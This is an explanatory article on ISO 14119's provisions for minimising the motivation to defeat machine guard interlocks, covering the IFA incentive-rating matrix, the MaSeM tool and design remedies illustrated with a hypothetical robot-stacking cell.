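# ISO 14119 and the motivation to defeat machine interlocks

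## What an interlock does and what ISO 14119 asks of the designer

ISO 14119 is the international standard for interlocks, the devices that stop a machine when someone opens its guard. A guard is a physical barrier, such as a door or fence, that keeps people away from the machine's hazards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 1998. The third and current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), came out that September. Most of its hundred or so pages cover hardware such as switches, bolts, keys and wiring.

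Workers sometimes defeat an interlock, meaning they disable or bypass it and run the machine without its intended protection. Under clause 8 of ISO 14119, the designer looks for reasons a worker might want to do this, removes them where possible, and makes the interlock harder to defeat if any remain.

### The parts of an interlocked door

The hinged door on an enclosed milling machine is a guard. A switch sits on the frame beside it, and a shaped metal tongue on the door slides into the switch as the door closes. The tongue is the actuator, the separate part of the interlock that conveys to the switch whether the guard is closed. The tongue and switch together make up the interlock, or "interlocking device", which ISO (2024) defines as a device whose purpose is to prevent hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, generally for as long as a guard is not closed.

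If the operator opens this door in mid-cut, the tongue leaves the switch, the switch's output changes, and the control system stops the spindle. Closing the door does not restart it. Under the definitions in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2013), the previous edition, a closed guard only permits the machine to run, and someone still has to give the start command. (The exception is a special "control guard", which starts the machine as it closes.)

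A machine takes time to stop, and a plain interlock lets the operator open the door at any moment. ISO therefore required that a person take longer to reach the hazard than the machine takes to stop. A spindle that takes ten seconds to run down does not meet this requirement if someone can open the door and reach it in one second. The designer could move the door further from the spindle, but machines do not always have room for this, as Görnemann (2016) notes in *Design and selection of interlocking devices in accordance with EN ISO 14119*, a white paper from the sensor maker SICK. The alternative is a guard locking device, which holds the door shut until the hazard has ceased.

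Guard locking comes in two designs. With unconditional unlocking, the operator can request access at any time. The request stops the machine, and the lock releases after a delay longer than the stopping time. With conditional unlocking, the lock releases only once the hazardous movement has ended. Either way the operator has to wait, and someone who opens the door many times a shift may come to resent it.

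ISO sorts interlocks into five types. The first four differ in whether the actuator physically works the switch and whether the actuator is coded, meaning made to work only with a certain switch.

| Type | How the switch detects the guard | Actuator | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanically | Uncoded | Cam or hinge |
| 2 | Mechanically | Coded | Shaped tongue |
| 3 | Without contact | Uncoded | Piece of metal in front of a proximity switch |
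| 4 | Without contact | Coded | Radio-frequency (RFID) tag |
| 5 | By transfer of a key | None; a key takes its place | Door lock and power switch that share one key |

The milling machine's door has a type 2 interlock. In a type 5, or trapped-key, interlock, a key stays locked in the power switch while the machine runs. Turning the power off frees the key, which then opens the door. The door lock holds the key until someone shuts the door again. A person who goes inside can also carry a separate "personnel key", and nobody can start the machine without it.

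ISO attached a note to the four types in the 2013 edition to make clear that their numbers do not rank them and that the right choice depends on the risk assessment for the particular machine.

### What counts as defeat

ISO currently defines defeat more narrowly than everyday usage, as a reasonably foreseeable action, done by hand or with readily available objects, that makes an interlock inoperative or bypasses it. The action counts as defeat only if, as a result, someone uses the machine in a way the designer did not intend or without the necessary protective measures.

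The notes to the definition give examples of "readily available" objects, including screws, needles, bits of sheet metal, keys, coins, adhesive tape, string and wire. They also list screwdrivers, wrenches, hexagon keys and pliers, so a worker who unbolts the switch has defeated the interlock, as has one who tapes it down. Spare actuators count for every type of interlock, as do spare and master keys that nobody controls.

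A worker with a spare actuator can defeat the interlock on a door like the one on the milling machine. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers from the German statutory accident insurers, describes switches with separate actuators on safety doors as particularly susceptible to defeat. A worker can order a second actuator as a spare part, or unscrew the one on the door, because machine builders usually leave out the single-use screws that the switch maker supplies. With a loose actuator in the switch, the control system receives the signal for a closed door while the door is open.

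Some ways of bypassing an interlock fall outside the definition of "defeat". A technician who built an electronic copy of a coded tag or rewrote the control program would presumably not be using a readily available object, though the machine would be just as unprotected. The 2013 edition used "defeat" for any bypass and "defeat in a reasonably foreseeable manner" for the bypass that a designer had to guard against. The 2024 edition merges the two terms into "defeat", with the narrower meaning. This changes little for designers, since the earlier edition's measures were also aimed at foreseeable defeat. It matters more to readers who compare documents, because DGUV uses "defeating" for any bypassing of any safeguard, whether or not it is an interlock.

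The definition also depends on what the designer intended. If the designer has provided a setup mode that lets a trained person move the spindle slowly with the door open, using that mode as intended does not defeat the interlock.

### Its place among the safety standards

ISO arranges its machine-safety standards in three layers. Type-A standards set out concepts and principles for all machinery; the relevant one here is ISO 12100, on risk assessment and risk reduction. Type-B standards, including ISO 14119, deal with one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines. Type-C standards give detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines.

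ISO 12100 already required designers to consider the possibility of defeat when they estimated risk, according to *ISO 14119 (2013)*, an explanatory article by the interlock maker Fortress Safety. But KAN (2012), the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, observed that few product standards had so far included specific information on how to prevent defeat. ISO 14119 provides this information for interlocked guards. Other standards, chiefly ISO 13849-1 on the safety-related parts of control systems, cover the signal after it leaves the switch. ISO 13849-1 also has a subclause on minimising the motivation to defeat safety functions, which matters for safeguards that have no door.

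A designer should look for a type-C standard first. If one covers the machine, and the maker has designed and built the machine to it, its requirements take precedence over those of ISO 14119. A maker cannot, for example, rely on a milling-machine standard that the machine does not meet. If the type-C standard contains nothing on defeat, the general provision in ISO 14119 still seems to apply.

### The procedure as a flowchart

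ISO presents the procedure as a flowchart. Fortress Safety describes the 2013 version in four steps, and the 2024 edition devotes subclause 8.2 to the procedure.

1. Apply the basic measures for the design and mounting of interlocks.
2. Ask whether anyone would foreseeably still have an incentive to defeat the interlock. If not, the procedure ends here.
3. If so, ask whether a change of design or an additional operating mode can eliminate or minimise the incentive. If it can, make the change, and the procedure ends here.
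4. If the incentive persists, add measures that make defeat harder.

The basic measures are to fasten the switch and the actuator properly and to have the guard work the switch in the right direction. Direction matters because, if a closed door holds a plunger in, a strip of tape can do the same and the machine will run with the door open. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2007), an amendment to the first edition, required the opposite arrangement wherever a designer relied on a single cam-operated switch. In that arrangement, a cam pushes the plunger in as the door opens, so taping the plunger down only stops the machine. The basic measures also restrict type 3 interlocks, some of which respond to any suitable piece of metal. Fortress Safety reports that a designer may use them at this stage only where defeat is not foreseeable.

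Suppose the switch on the milling machine is well mounted, but the window in the door is too small for the setter to see the tool meet the workpiece. The setter then has a reason to work with the door open. DGUV lists an obstructed view as one cause of defeat, along with a slower work cycle and tasks that nobody can do with the safeguard active. One remedy is a transparent guard, the example used in NHP Electrical's *Safety Systems Must Be Designed For Productivity* (2014), another supplier's account of the flowchart. The other is an operating mode, and Fortress Safety mentions modes for setting, tool changing, fault finding, maintenance and watching the process. If a larger window satisfies the setter, the designer need not hide the switch or choose a more elaborate one. If no window or mode is enough, the designer turns to the added measures, such as a highly coded actuator.

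The word "minimise" in the third step allows some incentive to remain. The flowchart's branches are yes-or-no, so the designer needs a way to decide whether the remaining incentive is small enough. Annex G is meant to help with that decision and contains a method for rating the incentive task by task.

DGUV is also more cautious about the flowchart's early exits. It warns in its guide that workers may defeat a safeguard even when the incentive is low if doing so takes little time or material, so designers should make defeat harder from the start. That looks like the safer reading for the milling machine's door, where defeat takes a screwdriver and a minute. In practice the two positions differ little, since a designer who doubts that the incentive has gone can always answer "yes" at the second step. DGUV places the check after the designer has drawn up the protection concept, and recommends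 that the future operating companies and operators take part in it.

Some accounts give too little attention to removing the incentive to defeat an interlock. Görnemann goes from basic measures to evaluating the incentive and then directly to added measures, without mentioning its removal. While the current edition was still in draft, Fortress Safety, which sells interlocks, complained that the committee was working on added measures and not on the question of why an operator would want to defeat an interlock. It argued that when designers concentrate on making defeat harder, the problem "just moves elsewhere". The finished standard supports the complaint to some extent, though page counts are a crude guide. In the 2013 edition, the clause has about two pages of general provisions and three of added measures. In the 2024 edition, system design and the procedure still take about two pages,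 but the added measures, which make defeat harder, take about five, including one on trapped keys.

### Editions and clause numbers

People still cite the older editions, which have different numbers. The European standard EN 1088 dates from 1995. Its counterpart, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1998), was the first international edition, and the European standards body CEN published it under the EN 1088 number. The 1998 edition had provisions against defeat in subclause 5.7 but did not define the word.

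In May 2007 ISO replaced all of subclause 5.7. The amendment's introduction cites research showing that operators often try to defeat interlocks, and attributes the possibility of defeat mainly to shortcomings in the machine's design. The new text exempted a designer from the requirements for the interlock itself if the safety function had other measures against defeat. One such measure was to remove the foreseeable reason for defeat, for instance by providing operating modes for every foreseeable task in the machine's life. A designer could therefore remove the reason instead of hardening the interlock, but the text did not require trying this first.

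The second edition, published in October 2013, addressed defeat in clause 7, "Design to minimize defeat possibilities of interlocking devices", and added the rating method as Annex H. In Europe it replaced EN 1088 after an 18-month transition. The draft that ISO put to a vote in January 2021 changed "defeat possibilities" in the title of clause 7 to "the motivation to defeat". In the 2024 edition, a new clause 4 on symbols pushed the later clause numbers up by one, so the provision became clause 8, "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", and the basic measures moved from clause 5 to clause 6. The rating method moved from Annex H to Annex G because the new edition removed an older annex of miscellaneous examples.

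The foreword to the 2024 edition lists five main changes, and the new title of clause 8 is not among them:

- a technical specification on trapped keys has become Annex K;
- the standard now defines trapped-key systems and type 5 interlocks;
- one table has been improved and renamed;
- Annex I contains new test procedures;
- a technical report on faults that go unnoticed when several interlocks share one circuit has become Annex J.

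Someone who read only the foreword would take this for an edition about trapped keys and testing.

### How binding the provision is

Clause 8 is normative, so a maker must follow it to claim compliance with the standard. Annex G is informative, which means it offers help but a designer may rate the incentive another way. The difference carries over into European law. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the British printing of the latest European version, reproduces ISO's text unchanged and adds a table that matches clauses to the legal requirements for machinery. The table includes Clause 8 but not Annex G.

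A normative clause in an ISO standard can contain both requirements, marked by "shall", and recommendations, marked by "should". The 2007 amendment used both. Where a designer relied on the interlock itself to prevent defeat, the amendment recommended providing measures to an extent that depended on the likelihood of an attempt and on the risk. It required the risk assessment to supply that information and the measures to include at least one from a list.

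The suppliers' accounts of the 2013 procedure differ slightly. Görnemann writes that the user "shall" apply the basic measures and then "shall" evaluate the strength of the motivation, and Fortress Safety also treats the procedure as a requirement. In NHP Electrical's softer account, the designer must consider ways to remove the incentive, but the standard only "recommends" measures that make defeat difficult. NHP seems to understate this last point, because the table of measures that Görnemann reproduces marks some as mandatory and others as recommended. Together, these sources suggest that a designer has to look for the incentive and consider removing it, but does not have to succeed, since otherwise the fourth step would have no purpose.

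The scope of the 2024 edition refers only to "guidance on measures to minimize the possibility of defeat", which is milder than the title of clause 8 might suggest. A buyer writing the provision into a contract, or an inspector citing a breach of it, should therefore quote the exact sentence of clause 8 and check whether its verb expresses a requirement or a recommendation.

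## Rating the incentive to defeat, task by task

At the second step of the flowchart, the designer must decide whether it is foreseeable that anyone would still want to defeat the interlock. The rating method in Annex G came from IFA, the German statutory accident insurers' research institute for occupational safety. It is a table, called the IFA matrix, with a row for each task people do on the machine.

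DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) is IFA's account of the method, by the engineer Ralf Apfeld. It starts from a study of defeated safeguards on metalworking machines that the insurers published in 2006. The study showed that workers generally leave a safeguard alone if it does not hinder their work. If it does, they are tempted to get round it, and the benefit of doing so depends on the task. According to DGUV's *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, defeat occurred mainly during setup, retooling and fault clearing, but also in automatic running, and the wish to see the process was a major reason. A single rating for the whole machine would hide these differences, so IFA rates the incentive to defeat each safeguard separately for each task.

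The person filling in the matrix asks someone who knows how to operate the machine what advantages defeating the safeguard would have for the work. The means of defeat do not matter, even if they fall outside ISO's definition, because the matrix covers only what the worker gains.

### A robot cell as an illustration

In a hypothetical cell, a robot lifts boxes off a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet. A fence with one interlocked door surrounds the robot. The figures for the cell are also hypothetical.

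The cell has two operating modes. In automatic mode the robot runs its program, and in manual mode a setter moves it a little at a time from a control panel outside the fence. The builder has wired the door so that opening it stops the robot in either mode.

About 12 times in an eight-hour shift, a box twists on the conveyor and jams inside the fence. The operator needs 25 seconds to straighten it. Using the door adds 65 seconds, because the operator has to stop the robot, wait for it to come to rest, open the door, close it afterwards, press the reset button and restart the program. Defeating the interlock would therefore save about 13 minutes per shift (12 × 65 seconds), just under 3% of the working time.

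During a jam, the robot stands still because no box has reached it, and it starts again as soon as a sensor detects the next one. An operator who enters through a door with a defeated interlock and frees the jammed box may start the robot while standing within its reach.

Setup is rarer. When the product changes, a setter teaches the robot new positions. The setter has to stand next to the gripper while the robot moves, to see whether the gripper meets the box squarely. Neither mode allows this, because the robot stops when the door opens.

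### Listing the tasks and modes

The left-hand column of the matrix contains the tasks in the machine's life. In the English version in Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a guide from a maker of safety components, there are nine:

- initial operation;
- program test or test run;
- setup, adjustment, conversion and tooling;
- machining;
- removing swarf (metal chips) by hand;
- changing the workpiece by hand;
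- manual intervention for troubleshooting;
- checking and random sampling;
- manual intervention for measuring and fine tuning.

Next to the tasks come five columns for operating modes, which Pilz gives as automatic, setup, test run, process monitoring and service.

These are machine tool tasks, so designers of other kinds of machines have to adapt them. The list looks short even for a machine tool, because it has no separate rows for maintenance and cleaning, which DGUV's guide for manufacturers says designers should also consider. The guide also says the future operating company should describe some of the tasks, for example in its specification. If that information is missing or incomplete, the manufacturer has to find out what the tasks are or define them.

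The builder and the customer should also discuss conditions at the customer's site and the material the machine will process, because these can change the list. A builder who tests the robot cell with stiff new boxes might see one jam a day and leave jams off the list. The customer may use soft recycled boxes in a damp warehouse and get 12 jams a shift.

An unlisted task gets no rating, so a gap in the list can only make the result too low. The forgotten tasks are often the awkward ones. IFA observes in its 2011 account that if designers overlook a task such as setup, defeat becomes unavoidable because nobody could otherwise use the machine.

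To use the matrix, the assessor also needs a complete protection concept that includes all the intended modes and safeguards. During design, these may exist only on paper. For the robot cell, the assessor lists the tasks of automatic running, jam clearing, setup, cleaning and fault finding, and enters the two modes.

### Two questions with a yes or no answer

The assessor first checks whether the machine's manufacturer permits the task in the mode that people would use for it. This matters because some modes offer much less protection than others. IFA's example is process monitoring, a mode for watching the work from close by. For technical reasons, few protective measures are possible in this mode, so it is permissible only under narrow conditions, and only the operating company's own organisation can ensure that people follow them. If a worker selects the mode to remove swarf because the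 machine then runs with its door open, IFA counts this as defeat, even though the worker has not touched the door switch.

The second question is whether anyone can do the task without defeating the safeguard. If the answer to either question is "no", the rating for that row is settled, and IFA sees no point in assessing the benefits. DGUV's *A new app* (2018), a two-page summary of the method, says such a machine is not safe, however the assessor ranks the benefits.

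Of the five tasks in the robot cell, only setup fails the second question, because the setter cannot see the gripper properly from outside the fence and the robot stops when the setter opens the door to go in. All five tasks pass the first question. For setup, the mode is permissible because manual mode is provided for that task.

### What the worker would gain

For each remaining task, the assessor imagines that the safeguard does not exist and considers what the operator would gain. A 0 stands for no benefit, + for a slight one and ++ for a substantial one. Eleven benefits have columns of their own:

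- easier or more convenient work;
- faster work or higher productivity;
- flexibility, for example to take larger workpieces;
- higher precision;
- better visibility;
- better audibility;
- less physical effort;
- reduced travel;
- greater freedom of movement;
- improved flow of movement;
- avoidance of interruptions.

Some incentives to defeat an interlock are easy to overlook from a desk. An experienced machinist may listen to a cut as well as watch it, and an enclosure that muffles the noise makes it harder to hear that a tool has gone blunt. An interruption can also cause more than a short delay. Some machines lose their reference position when a safeguard stops them, and on others the workpiece is no longer usable. DGUV's guide for manufacturers has a checklist that covers both effects of a stop.

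Pilz's version ends with an empty column where the assessor can add further benefits. One could be fewer false stops, if a door switch clogs with dust and stops the machine needlessly. According to the same DGUV checklist, staff may disable a safeguard because they have trouble keeping it in working order.

The assessor imagines the safeguard gone, so the matrix leaves out how hard it would be to defeat. The rating is the same whether the worker would need ten seconds or an hour to disable the switch, and whether or not the worker would risk dismissal. The matrix also has no column for the danger. The designer deals with danger in the risk assessment and with the difficulty of defeat at the fourth step of the flowchart.

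IFA does not set the number of seconds at which + becomes ++. In the robot cell, defeating the interlock would cut the time the operator spends on jams from 18 minutes a shift to 5. A rating of ++ seems right for that saving, though someone could defend a single + because 13 minutes is only 3% of a shift. The result would be the same with either rating.

### From the entries to a result

IFA derives one of three results for each task:

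- **Low:** the row contains no + or ++.
- **Present:** the row contains at least one + or ++.
- **High:** the task takes place in a mode that does not permit it, or nobody can do it without defeating the safeguard.

For the door of the robot cell, the matrix might look like this, with only the columns that have an entry other than 0:

| Task | Does the mode permit it? | Possible without defeat? | Benefits if there were no door | Incentive |
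|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic running | Yes | Yes | None | Low |
| Jam clearing | Yes | Yes | Faster ++, easier + | Present |
| Setup | Yes | No | Not rated | High |
| Cleaning | Yes | Yes | Avoids interruption + | Present |
| Fault finding | Yes | Yes | Better visibility ++, faster + | Present |

Automatic running gets zeros because nobody needs to be inside the fence while the robot is stacking, and the operator can see it well enough through the mesh. If the fence were sheet metal, the operator would see better without it, and the row's rating would change to "present".

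Once a shift, the operator sweeps scraps of cardboard out of the cell while the robot is stopped. Without the door, the robot could keep stacking while the operator sweeps. The benefit is small, but DGUV's guide reports that workers often do such jobs on a running machine with the guards open, to do them faster or more thoroughly, even where the instructions require a standstill.

Fault finding might involve a gripper that occasionally drops a box. A technician can usually trace the cause from outside, using the control panel messages and the view through the mesh, but standing next to the moving gripper would be quicker and show much more.

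The overall result for the door is "high", because setup is "high" and IFA takes the worst task as the result for the safeguard.

According to IFA, a "low" rating means that the safeguard evidently does not impair the work, so the designer does not need to act. If workers defeat it anyway, poor design is not the cause. A "present" rating means that the safeguard hinders the work and the designer should look for improvements. A machine rated "high" is unsafe. IFA concludes that it does not meet the essential requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive, so the maker may not give it a CE mark, which makers use to declare that a product complies with EU law.

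IFA describes a machine with a "high" incentive to defeat as one that nobody can operate without defeating the interlock. Taken literally, this is too strong for the robot cell, which can stack boxes for weeks with its door shut. But the product will eventually change, and the setter cannot set up the cell for the new one without defeating the interlock.

### Why the worst task decides

IFA rules out averaging or weighting the ratings across tasks. For the robot cell, if "low" counts as 0, "present" as 1 and "high" as 2, the five tasks average (0 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 1, which is "present", even though one task is rated "high".

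Weighting the tasks by time makes the door look even better. Suppose an average 480-minute shift includes 18 minutes of jam clearing, 10 of cleaning, 10 of fault finding and 5 of setup, and the robot runs automatically for the other 437. The weighted average is then (18 + 10 + 10 + 2 × 5) ÷ 480 = 0.1, very nearly "low". By this calculation the builder could leave the door as it is, although nobody can set up the robot without defeating the door's interlock.

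IFA's reason for the rule is that people may not undo a defeat after they finish the task. A setter who puts a spare actuator in the door switch on Monday may leave it there. On Tuesday the operators can open the door without stopping the robot, which saves them 13 minutes a shift, so they have little reason to take the actuator out. A defeat made for a task that takes up 1% of the time then removes the protection from all the other tasks.

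For the same reason, how often a task occurs does not affect the rating, as DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) points out. If the conveyor jammed once a month instead of 12 times a shift, the row for jam clearing would still read "present".

This reasoning depends on the defeat staying in place, and a control system that detected a door signal that always read "closed" would weaken it. The rule would still be sound, because a setter who removes the spare actuator afterwards has still worked next to a moving robot without protection, and safe automatic running doesn't make up for that.

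### The MaSeM web application

IFA first offered the matrix as an Excel sheet and later as an app for phones and tablets. DGUV's *MaSeM* describes the current tool, a web application. The name is short for the German phrase meaning "incentive to defeat protective devices on machines".

The user enters the machine's operating modes and safeguards, then every task people do in the area each safeguard protects. For each task, the user selects or types in the benefits of defeat and rates them, and the application calculates the incentive. An Excel sheet covers one safeguard, but a MaSeM project can cover several on the same machine. If the robot cell also had a light curtain (a row of beams that stops the robot when someone breaks one) where the pallets leave, the user could rate both the door and the curtain in one project. MaSeM then generates a report with all the entries, which a maker can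 file with the risk assessment.

Anyone can use MaSeM for free after registering with an email address. It then works offline and synchronises the data later, which helps in a factory hall with poor reception. DGUV accepts no liability for the content and does not guarantee support. DGUV recommends the tool for use during design, before delivery or on a machine already in service, but only by people familiar with the machine's operation.

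IFA completed the development project in January 2022 and used it partly to try out new in-house standards for writing software. According to DGUV's project summary, the application passed its technical and functional tests. Those tests did not check whether workers defeat safeguards rated "high" more often than the others, and the summary reports no such comparison.

### Benefit and behaviour

The matrix gives the same result for two factories that buy the same robot cell, even if they supervise and pay their operators differently. Suppose that in one, the supervisor checks the door switch every morning and calls the builder when the operators complain. In the other, the operators' bonus depends on the number of boxes stacked, and the supervisor ignores tampering. Operators in the second factory are much more likely to defeat the switch with a spare actuator.

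IFA acknowledged in 2011 that nobody can tell from a result of "present" in the matrix alone whether a worker would actually defeat the safeguard. That also depends on how much the hindrance bothers the individual and on whether the company tolerates, encourages or restricts defeat. The assessor can conclude only that certain tasks carry an incentive and need a closer look. IFA's later survey of safety professionals supports this caution. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* reports a statistically significant correlation between tolerance by management and the frequency of defeat, and the matrix has no column for management.

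This limitation is tolerable for a designer, who can change the door but not the bonus scheme. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a probability. IFA suggests that its method can help determine the likelihood of defeat, which the 2007 amendment required designers to assess. It also states, as a finding of the 2006 study, that the likelihood of defeating an unsuitable safeguard is directly proportional to the benefit. A scale of 0, + and ++ is too coarse to show proportionality, and the three results are coarser still. It seems safer to conclude only that a larger benefit makes defeat more likely.

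A "high" rating predicts defeat more firmly than "present" does. If the company needs the robot set up and nobody can do it with the interlock working, someone will defeat the interlock, whatever the supervisor's attitude. A "low" rating is less dependable than it looks, given DGUV's warning about safeguards that are quick and easy to defeat.

### Who answers the questions

The rating for fault finding can depend heavily on who answers. A designer who knows the diagnostic messages on the panel would answer "yes" to the second question, because a technician can do the job from outside the fence. A technician who once spent a night looking for a loose cable that lost contact only when the arm was fully stretched might answer "no", which changes the rating from "present" to "high". Disagreement about the pluses matters less, unless one person sees a slight benefit where the other sees none.

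The maker also has an interest in low ratings. According to IFA, a "high" rules out the CE mark and a "present" means more design work, while a row of zeros requires nothing further. The matrix itself would not show that a designer had entered zeros too readily.

IFA's instructions reserve the assessment for people familiar with the machine's operation. In 2021, DGUV added that manufacturers should repeat the assessment as the protection concept develops and include a future operator. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, which describes a trial in Quebec, likewise argues that ratings by safety practitioners alone would be subjective, because practitioners do not operate the machines.

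The wording of IFA's question probably helps too, because operators only have to describe what the work would be like without the door, not admit that they have ever defeated an interlock.

Rating the incentive is harder with a new design, because nobody has operated the machine yet. The checklist in DGUV's guide partly addresses this by recommending a review of earlier models for usability, faults and signs of defeat. Operators of a similar cell could tell the builder how often boxes jam and what they do about it.

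Even good answers go out of date. According to DGUV's guide, workers often defeat safeguards to cope with faults or to put off replacing worn parts. DGUV's 2021 advice adds that machines running outside their specification break down more, which encourages defeat. If the conveyor belt in the robot cell wears and the 12 jams a shift become 30, defeating the interlock saves more than half an hour, even though nobody has altered the door.

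### One plus or many

Cleaning the robot cell gets a single +. Jam clearing gets a ++ and a +, and defeating the interlock for it could save 13 minutes every shift. The incentive to defeat is rated "present" for both tasks, as it would be for a task with a ++ in all eleven columns.

In *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, the Canadian safety engineer Tomei (2012) proposes a finer scale. He scores each of the same eleven benefits, sets an acceptable number and also looks at the total. He argues that several benefits may each be too small to matter but still add up to a sufficient reason for defeat. With one point for + and two for ++, jam clearing and fault finding would score three each and cleaning one. A designer who accepted totals of up to two would redesign for the first two tasks but not for cleaning.

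The totals have their own weakness, because the benefits overlap and can be counted more than once. The same 65 seconds at the door make jam clearing both slower and less convenient, and an assessor could also enter a + for the walk to the reset button and another for the break in the flow of movement. The total would then rise from three to five, although the operator would save no more time. Tomei also leaves the designer to decide what total is acceptable. Under IFA's rule, overlaps do not change the rating, and several small benefits cannot be overlooked, because one benefit is enough to rate the incentive as "present".

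IFA replied in its 2018 summary that even the most minor benefit indicates an incentive, and that ranking the benefits only describes the incentive more closely. This position is consistent, but it makes a "low" rating hard to reach for any door people use while working. Opening and closing a door always takes a few seconds, so a strict assessor will enter a + for the time saved by defeating the interlock.

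This limits how useful the result is in the third step of the flowchart, where the designer may eliminate the incentive or only minimise it. The rating does drop from "high" to "present" when a new operating mode makes setup possible, which is the most important improvement. But a designer who halved the 65 seconds at the door would remove much of the reason for defeat, and jam clearing would still be rated "present". To judge whether the remaining incentive is small enough, the designer has to compare the individual entries, and the times they are based on, before and after the change.

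## Removing the incentive through design and operating modes

The incentive to defeat the interlock on the robot cell's door is rated "high", so the builder moves to the third step of the flowchart and looks for a design change or an additional operating mode that would reduce it.

DGUV tells manufacturers to follow the order of measures in ISO 12100, which puts safe design before safeguards. If the design already reduces a risk, the machine may not need a further safeguard at that point, leaving workers almost nothing to defeat. An operating mode for work with the door open is a weaker remedy because it leaves a person beside a moving machine. It suits only tasks that nobody can do from outside the fence or with the machine stopped.

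### Fewer reasons to go in

Boxes jam in the cell because they reach the fence at an angle, and soft recycled boxes do so most often. The builder fits guides that straighten each box before it enters. The handwheel for the guide width is outside the fence, so an operator can adjust the guides for a softer batch while the robot keeps stacking. Jams fall from 12 a shift to 4.

People often enter a cell for reasons unrelated to faults, such as reading a gauge, topping up the oil or turning an adjusting screw. DGUV makes the manufacturer responsible for providing service areas that are easy to reach, and often the simplest solution is to put the gauge or filling point outside the fence. This costs little at the design stage and much more once the cell is in production.

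People also open guard doors to see what the machine is doing. ISO 16090-1, the type-C standard for milling machines and machining centres, requires the maker to provide windows or some other means of watching a numerically controlled machine with the guards shut if people need to watch it more than once per shift. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Machine Tools Safety* (2024) reproduces this rule from the standard's 2022 edition. Coolant and chips can cover a window, so DGUV's checklist recommends deflectors or extraction to keep them out of the line of sight. It also recommends a layout that lets the operator see the control panel and the workpiece at the same time.

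A special operating mode alone may not remove the incentive to defeat a safeguard. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) reports that workers defeat safeguards even on machines that have safe modes for the task. The usual causes are a poor view and a slow pace of work.

### Choosing a guard for frequent access

Workers still need some access to the machine, and how often they need it affects the choice of guard. A fixed panel is cheap and has no switch to defeat, but a worker who has to undo eight bolts every morning will probably stop putting all of them back. DGUV's checklist, which cites the standard on guards, ISO 14120, requires a movable guard with an interlock if workers need access more than once a week.

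IFA suggested in its 2011 account for DGUV that a light curtain may suit people who often reach into the danger zone better than a door, since they have nothing to open or close. But a curtain would not stop a box that flew out of the gripper, and it has to stand far enough away for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. In the robot cell, a curtain would save the operator perhaps four seconds per jam but take up floor space, so the builder keeps the door.

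On a larger installation, the designer can divide the machine into areas that stop separately. If two robots work side by side behind separate doors, and a fence keeps people in one area from entering the other, opening one door need not stop both robots. The operator then loses less production by using the door properly.

### A quicker stop and restart

Most of the 65 seconds that the door adds to each jam goes on restarting the program. In hypothetical figures:

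| Step | Before (seconds) | After (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot and wait | 10 | 6 |
| Open and close the door | 4 | 4 |
| Press the reset button | 6 | 2 |
| Restart the program | 45 | 3 |
| **Total** | **65** | **15** |

In the original cell, the program could only start from the beginning. The robot went back to its starting position, and the operator typed in how many boxes were already on the pallet. The builder changes the control system so that it keeps the position and the count during a stop, and the robot resumes with the next box. The builder also moves the reset button from the main panel to a post beside the door.

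Under DGUV's guide, people must be able to interrupt the process to find a fault or check quality, with as little loss of time and material as possible. For machines that may lose their reference position, DGUV recommends guard locking where necessary, so that the machine comes to an orderly stop before the door opens. The operator waits a few seconds at the door but avoids a much longer restart, so the lock can reduce the incentive to defeat the interlock.

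However quick the restart is, someone must still check that the cell is empty. Under ISO 16090-1, if someone could be inside a machining centre without the operator seeing them, the maker has to provide a way to prevent a restart. This can be a sensor that detects people, a padlock on the open door, or two reset buttons that someone has to press within a limited time, first the one inside the danger zone and then the one outside. A single button is also acceptable if the person pressing it can see the whole danger zone. The robot cell's mesh gives a clear view from the post, so the builder uses one button and places it where nobody inside can reach it.

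Clearing a jam now takes 40 seconds, 25 to straighten the box and 15 for the door. With four jams a shift, defeating the interlock would save one minute (4 × 15 seconds) instead of 13. The quicker restart alone would have reduced the saving to three minutes (12 × 15 seconds), and the drop from 12 jams to four alone would have reduced it to a little over four minutes.

### Setup mode: moving the robot with the door open

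These changes don't help the setter, who has to stand beside the gripper while it moves. The builder therefore adds a setup mode that suspends the door's protection and substitutes other protective measures.

A machine with several operating modes needs a reliable mode selector. DGUV's *Sicherheitsbezogene Betriebsarten an spanenden Werkzeugmaschinen der Metallbearbeitung* (2021), an information sheet on operating modes for metalworking machines, divides the selector into three parts. An access system, such as a key or password, restricts who may choose the mode. The user then chooses with a switch or button, and a third part passes the choice to the safety controller, which carries out the control system's safety functions. Only one mode may be active at a time, which protects the setter from a colleague outside who tries to start automatic running.

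The access system keeps untrained people out of the riskier modes. DGUV requires higher qualifications for higher-risk modes and leaves the choice of people to the operating company. ISO 16090-1 gives an example with separate keys for setting, editing programs, manual intervention and service. It also requires people to select the mode from outside the danger zone, and turning the selector must not start the machine.

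ANSI, the American standards institute, describes a similar arrangement in ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots. The selector locks in each position, for example with a removable key, or the maker can use access codes.

The current editions of the robot standards ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2 date from February 2025. ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot cells, limits reduced speed to 250 millimetres per second, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by a member of the ISO robotics committee. The designer sets the actual speed for the application within this limit.

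At 250 millimetres per second, the gripper travels 25 centimetres while a startled setter hesitates for a second. If it moves at two metres per second in automatic mode, it would travel two metres. Reduced speed therefore gives the setter a chance to step back when the robot goes the wrong way, perhaps because of a mistyped position. However, a heavy arm moving slowly can still crush a hand against a pallet.

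The limit has to hold even if the ordinary control system fails. IBF Solutions lists reduced speed as a mandatory safety function with a default reliability of performance level d, the second-highest of five levels. A designer can depart from this default only after a more comprehensive risk assessment. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two specialists at a maker of robot controls, welcomed the draft's clarification that the control system must safely monitor the speed in this mode. The requirement applies to Class II robots, the class that covers all but very weak robots.

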